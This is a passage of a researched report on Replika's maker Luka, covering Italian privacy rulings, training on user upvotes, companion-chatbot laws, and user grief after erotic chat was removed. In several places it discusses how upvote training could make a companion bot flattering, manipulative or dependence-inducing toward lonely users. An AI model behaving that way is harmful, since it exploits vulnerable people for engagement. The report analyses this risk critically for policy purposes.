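The Garante found breaches of six articles. It explained the breach of Article 13 and the problem with the legal basis, but listed the other articles together without matching each to a fact. The last column of the table is therefore partly a reconstruction.

| Article | What it covers | Related finding |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Basic principles, such as using data lawfully and openly and collecting no more than necessary | The failings as a whole |
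| 6 | The need for a legal basis for each use of data | No basis that the authority could identify |
| 8 | Conditions for a child's consent to online services | No way of telling which users were children |
| 9 | Extra protection for sensitive data, such as data about health or sex life | None stated |
| 13 | What a company must tell people when it collects their data | A privacy policy that left out essential facts, especially about children's data |
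| 25 | Data protection built into a product's design and default settings | No age check and no block |

The GDPR lets an organisation use personal data on any of six grounds, called legal bases. One is that the organisation needs the data to carry out a contract with the person. A chatbot company can usually argue that it has to process a customer's messages because it has agreed to answer them.

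The Garante ruled that Luka couldn't rely on a contract to justify processing children's messages. Under Italian law, minors can't enter into a contract for a service like Replika, which involves handing over a substantial amount of personal data, so a child who accepts the terms of service hasn't formed a valid contract. The privacy policy was too vague for the authority to tell what other legal basis Luka might have had in mind.

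### An urgent limit on processing

The Garante imposed a "temporary limitation" on processing personal data, which took effect as soon as Luka received the order. The order did not formally ban the app, but a chatbot can't answer a message without processing it, and Luka complied by blocking access from Italy. The limitation also covered adults, because Luka had no age check and couldn't tell them from children.

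Luka had 20 days to report what it had done and offer any justification for the breaches. Ignoring the limit would have been a criminal offence. The authority's president, Pasquale Stanzione, signed the order alone under a rule for urgent cases, so it would have lapsed unless the board ratified it within 30 days. Luka could also have been fined up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, according to *Italy bans U.S.-based AI chatbot Replika from using personal data* (Pollina and Semeraro, 2023).

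The order contains nothing about upvotes, reactions or training, and it did not require Luka to remove erotic chat. Luka could have answered most of the order's specific objections with a reliable age check and a proper privacy policy, and then continued training a shared model on lonely adults' votes.

### What Luka disclosed about reactions

On 6 April 2023 the Garante asked Luka, among other things, whether it used people's data to train its system. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025) summarises Luka's answer of 8 May 2023, which distinguished two uses of the chats. "Chatbot Interaction" meant using a person's messages to reply to that person, and "Model Development" meant using chats to fine-tune the language model behind the chatbot.

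For Model Development, Luka said it used all six reactions to single messages and users' answers to the question about their mood. It also used "snippets", small parts of conversations that gave the context for a reaction or an answer.

Automated tools captured this material in real time and sent it to Luka's servers. Luka said it then removed names, addresses and other identifiers, shuffled the snippets and labelled the data. Its engineers used this data to evaluate the model, find patterns and develop filters against inappropriate replies. Luka also said it used reports of offensive messages to improve its models and prevent similar content.

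Luka's answer to the regulator is better evidence than a podcast interview because the regulator could punish the company. It confirms that in 2023 Luka was using votes, with pieces of the conversations around them, to fine-tune its model. It also shows that the mood question supplied training data. In its public safety post, Luka had written only that it aggregated and monitored the answers. But the Garante's summary doesn't give the number of votes or the weight of each reaction, so it still isn't possible to estimate how strongly the reactions affected the bot.

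Kuyda later denied that Luka trained its models on conversations in the app. The account may also help explain this denial, if she did not count anonymous snippets as conversations.

Luka told the Garante that it used no personal data for Model Development. That can only be true of the cleaned data, because the reactions and snippets came from identifiable accounts. Cleaning also does not change what the model learns from users' reactions. If a user likes the reply "You still have me", the exchange contains no name or address to remove, so the model learns the same preference with or without cleaning.

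Removing identifiers may even make some safeguards harder to apply. If Luka really couldn't connect a snippet to a person, it couldn't later delete the votes of a user who turned out to be 14, limit the influence of one who voted fifty times a day, or compare the votes of lonely users with those of others. Engineers could do these things before removing the identifiers, but the summary doesn't mention any such step.

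Luka relied on its contract with users as the legal basis for replying to them. It claimed a "legitimate interest" for Model Development, a ground that does not require consent. To use this ground, a company must have a genuine interest, need the data to pursue it, and show that the person's interests and rights do not outweigh it. A user's vulnerability could count against training at the last step. A company might have a good reason to learn which replies people like, but it would have to weigh that against the position of someone who confides in the bot during a crisis.

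Two other claims in the letter are doubtful. Luka said an age gate had kept out under-18s even before the order, which contradicts the Garante's check. It also said all adult content had been behind a paywall, which is hard to reconcile with Samantha Cole's experience of the free plan.

### The conditions of June 2023

Luka asked the Garante to lift the limit on 31 March and again on 26 April. It reported that it had added an age gate, rewritten its privacy policy and restricted sexual conversations to people who were already users on 1 February. After a hearing on 31 May, it offered to end sexual conversations for everyone in Italy. Italian users would have a free version and a paid version with romantic but not sexual content. Luka argued that the payment card would serve as an additional age check.

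On 22 June the Garante suspended the limit, subject to six conditions. Luka had to meet four of them by 28 July:

1. show Italian users an updated privacy policy before they registered
2. put an age gate on every registration page
3. add a cooling-off period, so that a child who had been turned away couldn't immediately enter an earlier birth date
4. give users an easy way to see, correct or delete their data, or to object to its use.

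The other two conditions required Luka to submit plans fifteen days before reopening in Italy. One plan was to keep out under-18s, possibly with software that analysed users' language. The other was to let users flag inappropriate replies and give feedback on their experience, so that the bot would not repeat those replies.

The last condition, which called for more feedback from users, was the one most closely related to the training loop. It made sense as a remedy for unwanted advances, because users have a reason to flag them, but it would do little about harmful replies that users enjoy. It also added less than it seems to, since Luka had told the authority in May that it already collected both kinds of response.

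On 14 July Luka replied that it had met all six conditions. It said the cooling-off period would last 24 hours and that the app would ask people to confirm their age again if they identified themselves as under 18.

### The decision of April 2025

The Garante opened formal penalty proceedings in February 2024. Luka did not reply to the charges or ask for a hearing. In its decision of 10 April 2025, the authority judged the company's conduct as it stood on 2 February 2023 and found three groups of breaches.

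The first concerned the legal basis. According to Luka's privacy policy from July 2022, the company used data when the service required it, users had consented, or the law otherwise allowed it. The policy didn't link any of these grounds to a particular use, and it gave no basis for developing the language model. Luka later submitted a data-protection impact assessment (a company's analysis of the risks of its data use) that named legitimate interest as the basis. But the assessment was undated and unsigned, and it didn't work through the three steps that legitimate interest requires. The Garante concluded that Luka had not shown it had chosen a basis before the order.

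The finding most relevant to upvotes is that Luka was fine-tuning a model on people's reactions without having established which legal ground allowed it. The authority did not decide whether legitimate interest could have justified the training if Luka had identified that ground in time.

The second group concerned transparency. The policy was available only in English, did not specify how long Luka kept data and was misleading about transfers to the United States. It also did not distinguish between using data to run the chatbot and using it to improve the model. An Italian user who pressed a thumbs-up in 2022 therefore couldn't have learned from the policy that the vote might help train a shared model.

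The third group concerned age checks. Luka had failed to keep children out, so it had collected data it did not need for an adult service, and it had not built suitable protection into the product. The Garante treated this as especially serious because the conversations were intimate. It also cited, without naming them, cases of self-harm that the foreign press had linked to the chatbot and that had reached the courts.

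The Garante dropped its charges about children's consent, under Articles 7 and 8 and part of Article 6, so the argument about contracts with minors, which had been prominent in 2023, played no part in the final finding. It reasoned that Replika was not offered to minors, and that Luka therefore had no duty to find a legal basis for processing that was not supposed to happen. This is hard to reconcile with the Garante's first order, which quoted terms of service that let children aged 13 and over use the app with permission.

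The charges in 2024 no longer included Article 9, which covers sensitive data. Luka had argued that users give explicit consent to the use of such details by volunteering them to the bot. The Garante didn't rule on this argument, though it could matter a great deal for a companion app, whose users often discuss their health and sex lives. A user who tells a bot about a suicide attempt for comfort has not obviously agreed to the use of that message for training.

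Luka had fixed some of the faults by then. Its privacy policy of February 2024 gave a legal basis for each use of data and stated clearly that the service was for adults. But the policy was still only in English, and the authority's technical tests found that the age checks were easy to defeat:

- A child who had registered with a false birth date could change it to the real one in the profile settings and keep using the app.
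- A user whom the age gate had rejected could open a private browser window and register with a different email address, even one that didn't exist.
- The app asked users to confirm their age only if they stated unmistakably that they were under 18, and missed other clear signs.

The tests also showed that users could flag conversations as inappropriate, which the Garante welcomed. But even with its power to demand information, the Garante could not find out what happened after a user flagged one.

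The authority gave Luka 30 days to correct the remaining faults. The Garante's press release of 19 May, *AI* (2025), announced a fine of €5 million. Insurance Journal's *Italy’s Data Watchdog Fines AI Company Replika’s Developer $5.6 Million* (2025) put that at about $5.6 million at the time. The fine was a quarter of the €20 million maximum that Pollina and Semeraro had reported, but large for a company of Luka's size. Pollina and Semeraro had put Replika's revenue at around $2 million a month in early 2023, and at that rate the fine equalled almost three months of sales.

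### The court challenge and the training inquiry

Luka had disputed the Garante's authority to hear the case. It said its only EU establishment was in the Netherlands, where staff helped make decisions about its language models. If so, the Dutch data-protection authority would normally have led the case. The Garante rejected the claim because Luka had neither named a Dutch company nor supplied any documents, and Luka's own terms described it as a Delaware company operating in San Francisco. The European Data Protection Board classed the case as national in *AI*, its summary of the decision.

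Luka challenged the decision in court. In May 2026 the Garante still listed the proceedings as pending on its website, and no ruling has become public since, so the findings and the fine could still change.

The separate inquiry into training may matter more for the feedback loop. In its April 2025 decision, the Garante reserved the right to examine the legal bases for the whole life cycle of Replika's AI system, and specifically mentioned further training of the language model, for which Luka claimed a legitimate interest. By 19 May it had opened the inquiry and asked Luka what kinds of data it used, how it had assessed the risks, and how it protected data while developing and training the model.

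It also asked whether Luka anonymised or pseudonymised the data. The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous data, which can't be traced to a person. It does apply to pseudonymous data, which can be traced with the help of additional information. A snippet without a name could be either. "I feel sad tonight" could come from anybody, but a description of a rare illness, a small town and a recent divorce might identify the writer.

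The inquiry could establish whether Luka was entitled to train on reactions and whether it had considered the risks to the people who supplied them. It is less suited to finding out how the training changed the bot, because a company can have a valid legal basis for using every vote and still produce a flattering or manipulative model. Comparing the model before and after training could test for that, but the questions the authority has made public don't include a request for such a comparison.

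No outcome of the inquiry is public as of late 2026, but the Garante has kept the subject on its agenda. On 2 July 2026 it presented a report on its work in 2025. The summary in Radio Radicale's *Presentazione della relazione dell'Autorità Garante per la protezione dei dati personali 2025* (2026) lists "relational AI" among the innovative fields in which the Garante had intervened.

### The American complaint and two state laws

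In January 2025 three advocacy groups, Encode, the Young People's Alliance and the Tech Justice Law Project, filed a complaint about Replika with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency. They alleged that Luka used deceptive marketing to attract vulnerable people and designed the bot to make them emotionally dependent. These allegations are not official findings. They mainly concern advertising and the bot's behaviour towards users, rather than the use of votes in training. They also cover the risk to fragile adults, which had played only a small part in the Italian breaches.

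California and New York have since passed laws on companion chatbots. California's Senate Bill 243, which the governor signed in October 2025, covers AI systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several interactions (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining companion chatbot*). New York's law, in force since 5 November 2025, is narrower and covers systems that remember earlier sessions, ask unprompted questions about emotions and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. Rijo points out that whether these laws apply depends on what a product does, whatever its maker calls it. Replika's memory and unprompted check-ins suggest that it would meet both definitions.

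Neither definition depends on how the chatbot learns. California's law requires operators to tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to have a protocol to keep the bot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. When operators know a user is a minor, they must also take measures against sexually explicit material and remind the user to take breaks. New York requires operators to remind users regularly that the chatbot is not human, and to have a protocol for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts.

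An early version of the Californian bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop a companion chatbot from encouraging greater engagement or giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, but legislators removed this clause before the bill passed. The clause applied to the bot's behaviour, but a company that rewarded its model for longer chats would have had trouble complying with it. The final law allows operators to train on engagement if they provide the required notices and safeguards.

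### The EU's ban on exploiting vulnerability

The EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative uses of AI since 2 February 2025. Article 5 prohibits systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if they distort the person's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The ban applies whether this distortion is the system's objective or only its effect, so a company could break it without intending to. This is relevant to a chatbot that has learned harmful replies from upvotes, because its developers may not have planned them.

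The ban therefore applies to what a system does to people, not to the choice of training data. It might not cover loneliness either. In guidelines from February 2025, the European Commission said that loneliness is not in principle a "specific social or economic situation", because anyone can experience it, but that exploiting it might fall under a related ban on manipulative and deceptive techniques. The first ban might still protect a lonely pensioner or teenager because of their age, but a lonely 40-year-old would probably have to rely on the related ban. Under either ban, an authority would need evidence that the bot had distorted someone's behaviour and that significant harm was at least likely, and such evidence is missing for Replika.

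### China's rules on human-like services

China's 2026 rules on human-like AI services began as a draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published in December 2025. The draft, which covered disclosure, replies and training, would have required providers to remind users that they were talking to an AI and to prompt them to take a break after two hours of continuous use. It would have barred providers from making it a design goal to replace social contact or induce dependence. It would also have required them to let users leave without obstruction, which would have ruled out many of the chatbot replies to users' goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues recorded.

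The draft barred providers from training on people's chats or sensitive personal information without separate consent, unless other laws allowed it. These clauses were only proposed, and a final text can differ from its draft. Such a consent rule would go further than Luka's claim of legitimate interest, because the chats of a user who did nothing would stay out of the training data. But it would not change how the model learns from those who agree. If the loneliest users were also the most willing to share their chats, their preferences would influence the model even more than before.

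## The removal of erotic chat and what it did to users

In early February 2023, Replika's bots began refusing sexual conversation with users who had exchanged explicit messages with them for months or years. If a user suggested something sexual, the bot replied, "Let's do something we're both comfortable with." Luka had not warned anyone. Kuyda told Tong that the company now allowed nothing beyond "PG-13 romance", roughly what an American film may show to young teenagers.

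Travis Butterworth, a leatherworker in Denver, had talked to his bot, Lily Rose, for three years and "married" her in the app. After the removal, he called her "a shell of her former self", though he sometimes saw glimpses of the old character before she turned cold again. Another user, Andrew McCarroll, said it felt as if the company had lobotomised his Replika.

Users lost more than erotic roleplay. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas et al., 2024) notes that the change apparently affected free users too, although only subscribers had access to erotic roleplay. An imprecise filter could explain this. If it wrongly blocked one affectionate message in 20, someone who sent 50 a day would get two or three refusals daily from a character that had never refused before. Luka was also preparing to move users to larger language models around this time, and a new model can respond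 in a different manner. Studies of the update may therefore have measured reactions to a change of model as well as to the filter.

### The Italian order and Kuyda's denial

The Garante issued its order on 2 February, and De Freitas and colleagues date the removal of erotic chat to 3 February. Many accounts treat the order as the cause. Harvard Gazette's *Chatbot attachment issues* (2026) links the removal to the authority's concerns about minors. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 disruptive changes to companion chatbots, attributes it to external regulatory or legal pressure. That attribution is based on company announcements and news coverage, not inside knowledge.

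Kuyda told Tong that the decision had nothing to do with the Italian ban or investors. She said on The Cognitive Revolution, "No one pressured us at all," and added that the company had accepted a small drop in revenue.

The order covered only users in Italy, so filtering Butterworth's messages in Denver did nothing to comply with it. But the company faced a possible fine, and it later cited the filtering when it asked the Garante to let it reopen. The order could therefore have led the company to filter messages elsewhere, even though it didn't legally require this.

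Press coverage may also have prompted both the order and Luka's filter. The Vice report came out three weeks before the order, which relied partly on journalists' tests. Kuyda's explanation is consistent with this. She said the decision to add the filter wasn't necessarily connected to outside events "apart from kind of more scrutiny towards AI". If a dated record showed that Luka began work on the filter before the order on 2 February, it would rule out the order as the trigger, though bad publicity might still have been one.

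Luka partly reversed the change by letting people who had joined before 1 February 2023 return to the earlier version. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* gives the best date for this, 24 March. That date fits the other evidence, because Tong's story of 20 March still described a ban on adult content, and Luka reported the exemption to the Garante in requests to reopen sent on 31 March and 26 April. Existing users were therefore without erotic chat for about seven weeks, and people who joined later did not get it back.

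### What users wrote afterwards

De Freitas and colleagues collected 12,793 posts made in Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. Posts rose from an average of 93 a day before the removal to 374 a day after it. Negative posts rose from 23 to 141 a day, or from about 25 to 38 per cent of the total. The researchers found no similar rise in the same weeks of 2022, or after a different Replika update in June 2023.

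After the removal, posts that mentioned refunds rose from 3 to 321. Posts containing terms from a mental-health dictionary, such as "I feel alone", rose from 4 to 63, which was still only 0.65 per cent of posts in the later period. The researchers read 100 posts that their software had classified as sad. Sixty-five expressed sadness explicitly, and 40 linked it to the total loss of the user's Replika. Many of these people evidently felt they had lost someone, even though the app still opened and a character with the same name still answered.

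The widely quoted figures on 54,861 Reddit posts come from a later paper by De Freitas and colleagues, published in Nature Human Behaviour in 2026. It compares posts from the 30 days before and after two events, the Replika removal and OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025. According to Harvard Gazette, negative posts rose from 13 to 38 per cent in the Replika forums and from 20 to 33 per cent in the ChatGPT forums. Among posts expressing attachment-related loss, about 20 per cent of those about Replika and 15 per cent of those about ChatGPT also mentioned mental health. Infobae's *Por qué las actualizaciones de chatbots emocionales pueden tener impacto* (2026) reported that a language model classified the posts and two of the researchers checked 350 by hand.

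The two papers cover the same Replika event and largely the same weeks, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first. They report similar levels of negativity afterwards but different levels before, 25 per cent in one and 13 per cent in the other, most likely because they used different classification software. The rise could be about 13 percentage points or about 25, depending on how the software classifies ordinary complaints.

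In May 2024, Henriksen and colleagues downloaded 1,993 posts from the main Replika forum, about half of them the most popular posts of 2023 and the rest new posts from 2024. Two researchers coded 111 of these posts, with 4,401 comments, and stopped when they found no new themes. Users described "Post Update Blues", their distress after the bot's behaviour changed, and called themselves Luka's "test bunnies". Some had tried to recreate their companions on other apps. The study describes these reactions in detail but can't show how common they were, and popular posts probably over-represent strong feelings.

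All three studies rely on people who chose to write on Reddit. The 12,793 posts came from 3,784 accounts, equal to about 1.5 per cent of the 250,000 subscribers that Tong reported. Kuyda said a small minority was upset, and the posts can't be used to confirm or refute that. When posting quadruples after a change, many of the posters are new, so a rise in negative posts doesn't show that the same people became unhappier. A post about despair also doesn't establish a diagnosis. Users who had chosen "friend" and stopped receiving sexual messages had little reason to post about it, so these samples record the harm of the removal much better than its benefits.

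### Identity and the option to go back

To test cause and effect, De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update that either left their companion the same or made it turn cold and reject attempts to spend time together. Half of each group also read that they could return to the original version. Participants then rated how much they would mourn, from 0 to 100.

| Imagined update | No way back | Option to return |
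|---|---|---|
| Companion unchanged | 8 | 16 |
| Companion turns cold | 51 | 39 |

The option to return reduced mourning for a cold companion, but people still mourned it much more than an unchanged one. The option also made people with an unchanged companion slightly more uneasy, perhaps because it suggested that something had changed. The ratings fit the researchers' view that people mourn when they think the companion is no longer the same individual. However, participants were rating an imaginary event, and most saw their companion as a friend and didn't pay for a subscription.

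Technical improvements can have a similar effect. In another experiment, people's average mourning score was 21 when they imagined that their companion had become better at understanding language, compared with 14 for no change. When the improvement also allowed the companion to love more than 600 other users at once, the score was 40. Real companion apps already serve many users with one model, but each user talks to what looks like a separate character.

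### Why a correction hurts attached users

Upvotes from users who want romance can make a shared model more romantic with everyone. Reducing its advances for users who dislike them then also takes away some of what the other users had upvoted.

The conflict grows with time because people who dislike a flirtatious bot tend to leave, while people who enjoy it stay and build a history with the character. A company that corrects the model after a year will therefore disappoint a larger share of its remaining customers than it would have after a month. Most of the messages it receives will ask for the old bot back, since many of the people it should have protected have already left and new users don't know what they have been spared.

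The removal of flirtation also feels more sudden than its increase. In the earlier invented example, ten rounds of training raised flirtation from 5 to 39 per cent of replies, by at most about six points a round. A filter can cut that to almost nothing overnight. If the company leaves the underlying model unchanged, the model will keep writing affectionate openings and the filter will block what follows. The user then sees the chatbot begin an affectionate exchange and refuse to continue it, which would fit Butterworth's glimpses of the old Lily Rose.

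How much of this applies to Replika is unknown. Luka did train on upvotes, but even without them, an unfiltered model and paid selfies could have led people to expect sexual content, and removing it would have hurt them in the same way. Luka had also encouraged the attachment. In her first podcast interview that February, Kuyda illustrated the value of a companion by asking what people would pay for a best friend, or "to not have them taken away from you".

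### What Luka could have done instead

Luka had at least four options, and each of them left somebody worse off.

| Option | Whom it protects | Whom it hurts |
|---|---|---|
| Filter for everyone at once | Children and all recipients of unwanted advances | People in romantic or sexual relationships with a bot |
| Separate models or filters by relationship setting | Users who chose "friend" | Children who choose "partner", and adults who want a partner but find the bot too aggressive |
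| Opt-in for verified adults | Children, and adults who don't want sexual content | Adults who can't or won't prove their age |
| Gradual change with notice | Attached users, who can prepare | Anyone who receives unwanted advances in the meantime |

The best argument for the filter is that Luka, without an age check, couldn't have exempted adults that day without exempting children too.

Separating users by relationship setting would have spared many of them grief. The setting already existed, but reviewers had complained that the bot ignored it, so Luka would have needed a filter to enforce it. Training a separate partner model on votes from users who chose the partner setting could also have made that model more extreme.

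Age verification addresses the Garante's main concern more directly than any other option, but it takes time to build and can link a person's legal identity to a record of their sexual conversations. Some of the users Henriksen and colleagues studied already feared that the company or the authorities might use those conversations against them. Kuyda preferred to keep adult chat out of Replika and thought separate products should offer it. A second app would have kept sex away from people who wanted a friend, but it would not have given Lily Rose back to Butterworth unless Luka had moved the characters across.

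Luka had reason to expect trouble if it gave no notice. Kuyda said on the podcast that when the company once removed the option to choose the bot's profile picture, the outcry was "insane", with many one-star reviews. The evidence that notice helps is mixed. Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which a warning reduced people's sense of loss when an interaction with an AI ended, especially among strongly attached people. In their own analysis of Reddit posts around 19 disruptions, poor communication made no clear difference to the immediate reaction, but signs of depression increased more in the days after poorly communicated disruptions.

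Practical help was more clearly associated with the immediate reaction. Do and colleagues counted measures such as exporting conversations, refunds and temporary access to the old model. The odds that a post expressed loneliness rose about 49 per cent more when a company offered none of these than when it offered at least one. That figure is very uncertain because it is based on only 19 events, and the companies that offered help may have differed in other ways.

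A slow change might not be kinder than an announced one. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) proposes that people feel a loss when several of a companion's defining traits change at once in ways they can't reconcile with their idea of it, which would favour changing one trait at a time. But a partner who grows slightly colder every week may hurt as much as one who changes overnight, and none of these studies compared the two.

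Luka could have filtered sexual content at once for free users and for everyone in friend mode, while giving subscribers with romantic partners a month's notice and a way to save their conversations. The payment card would have been a weak age check, and some paying users would have received unwanted advances for another month. But this would have protected the people with the strongest complaint, those who had asked for a friend, without immediately changing every established relationship. The exemption in March came too late to prevent the grief. Registration date was also a poor criterion, because it exempted a child who had registered in January with a false age but not an adult who joined in February.

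### Model changes since 2023

Replika now has its version history, but other companies have been slow to adopt such measures. Of the 30 disruptions that Do and colleagues catalogued between February 2023 and May 2026, 20 came without adequate notice and 22 without any practical help.

OpenAI repeated part of Luka's mistake in August 2025. It had advertised GPT-5 in advance, but users lost the older models without warning, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. Torment Nexus' *People fall in love with all kinds of things including AI* reports that the company at first refused to let them go back, then changed its mind after a petition and angry posts. A study of 1,482 posts from the protest, described in The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events*, found signs of emotional attachment in about 27 per cent of them.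 It concluded that loss of choice was the main trigger for the collective protest, and that neither attachment nor disrupted work explained it alone.

Character.AI gave more notice when it restricted teenagers. In October 2025 it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by late November, and until then it limited them to two hours a day. Some users still found the loss highly distressing, according to research cited by Do and colleagues. Chai experimented with showing users only the last 14 days of their chat history, and people objected that they resumed older conversations.

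Keeping an old version available also has drawbacks. If it made unwanted advances, it will keep making them to anyone who returns to it, and its availability may prolong grief. *What Happens When an AI Companion “Dies”?*, a forum summary of an MIT Media Lab paper, describes users who believed their companion still existed but that the company had trapped or censored it. When the loss seemed reversible, some became stuck trying to restore the old personality.

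Luka may also find it harder to keep old versions of Replika now that outside providers generate its replies. Luka could preserve its own model from January 2023 for as long as it paid for the servers, but it can offer a supplier's model only while the supplier allows it. Janitor AI, a role-play app in Do and colleagues' catalogue, lost access to a model because of the supplier's terms.
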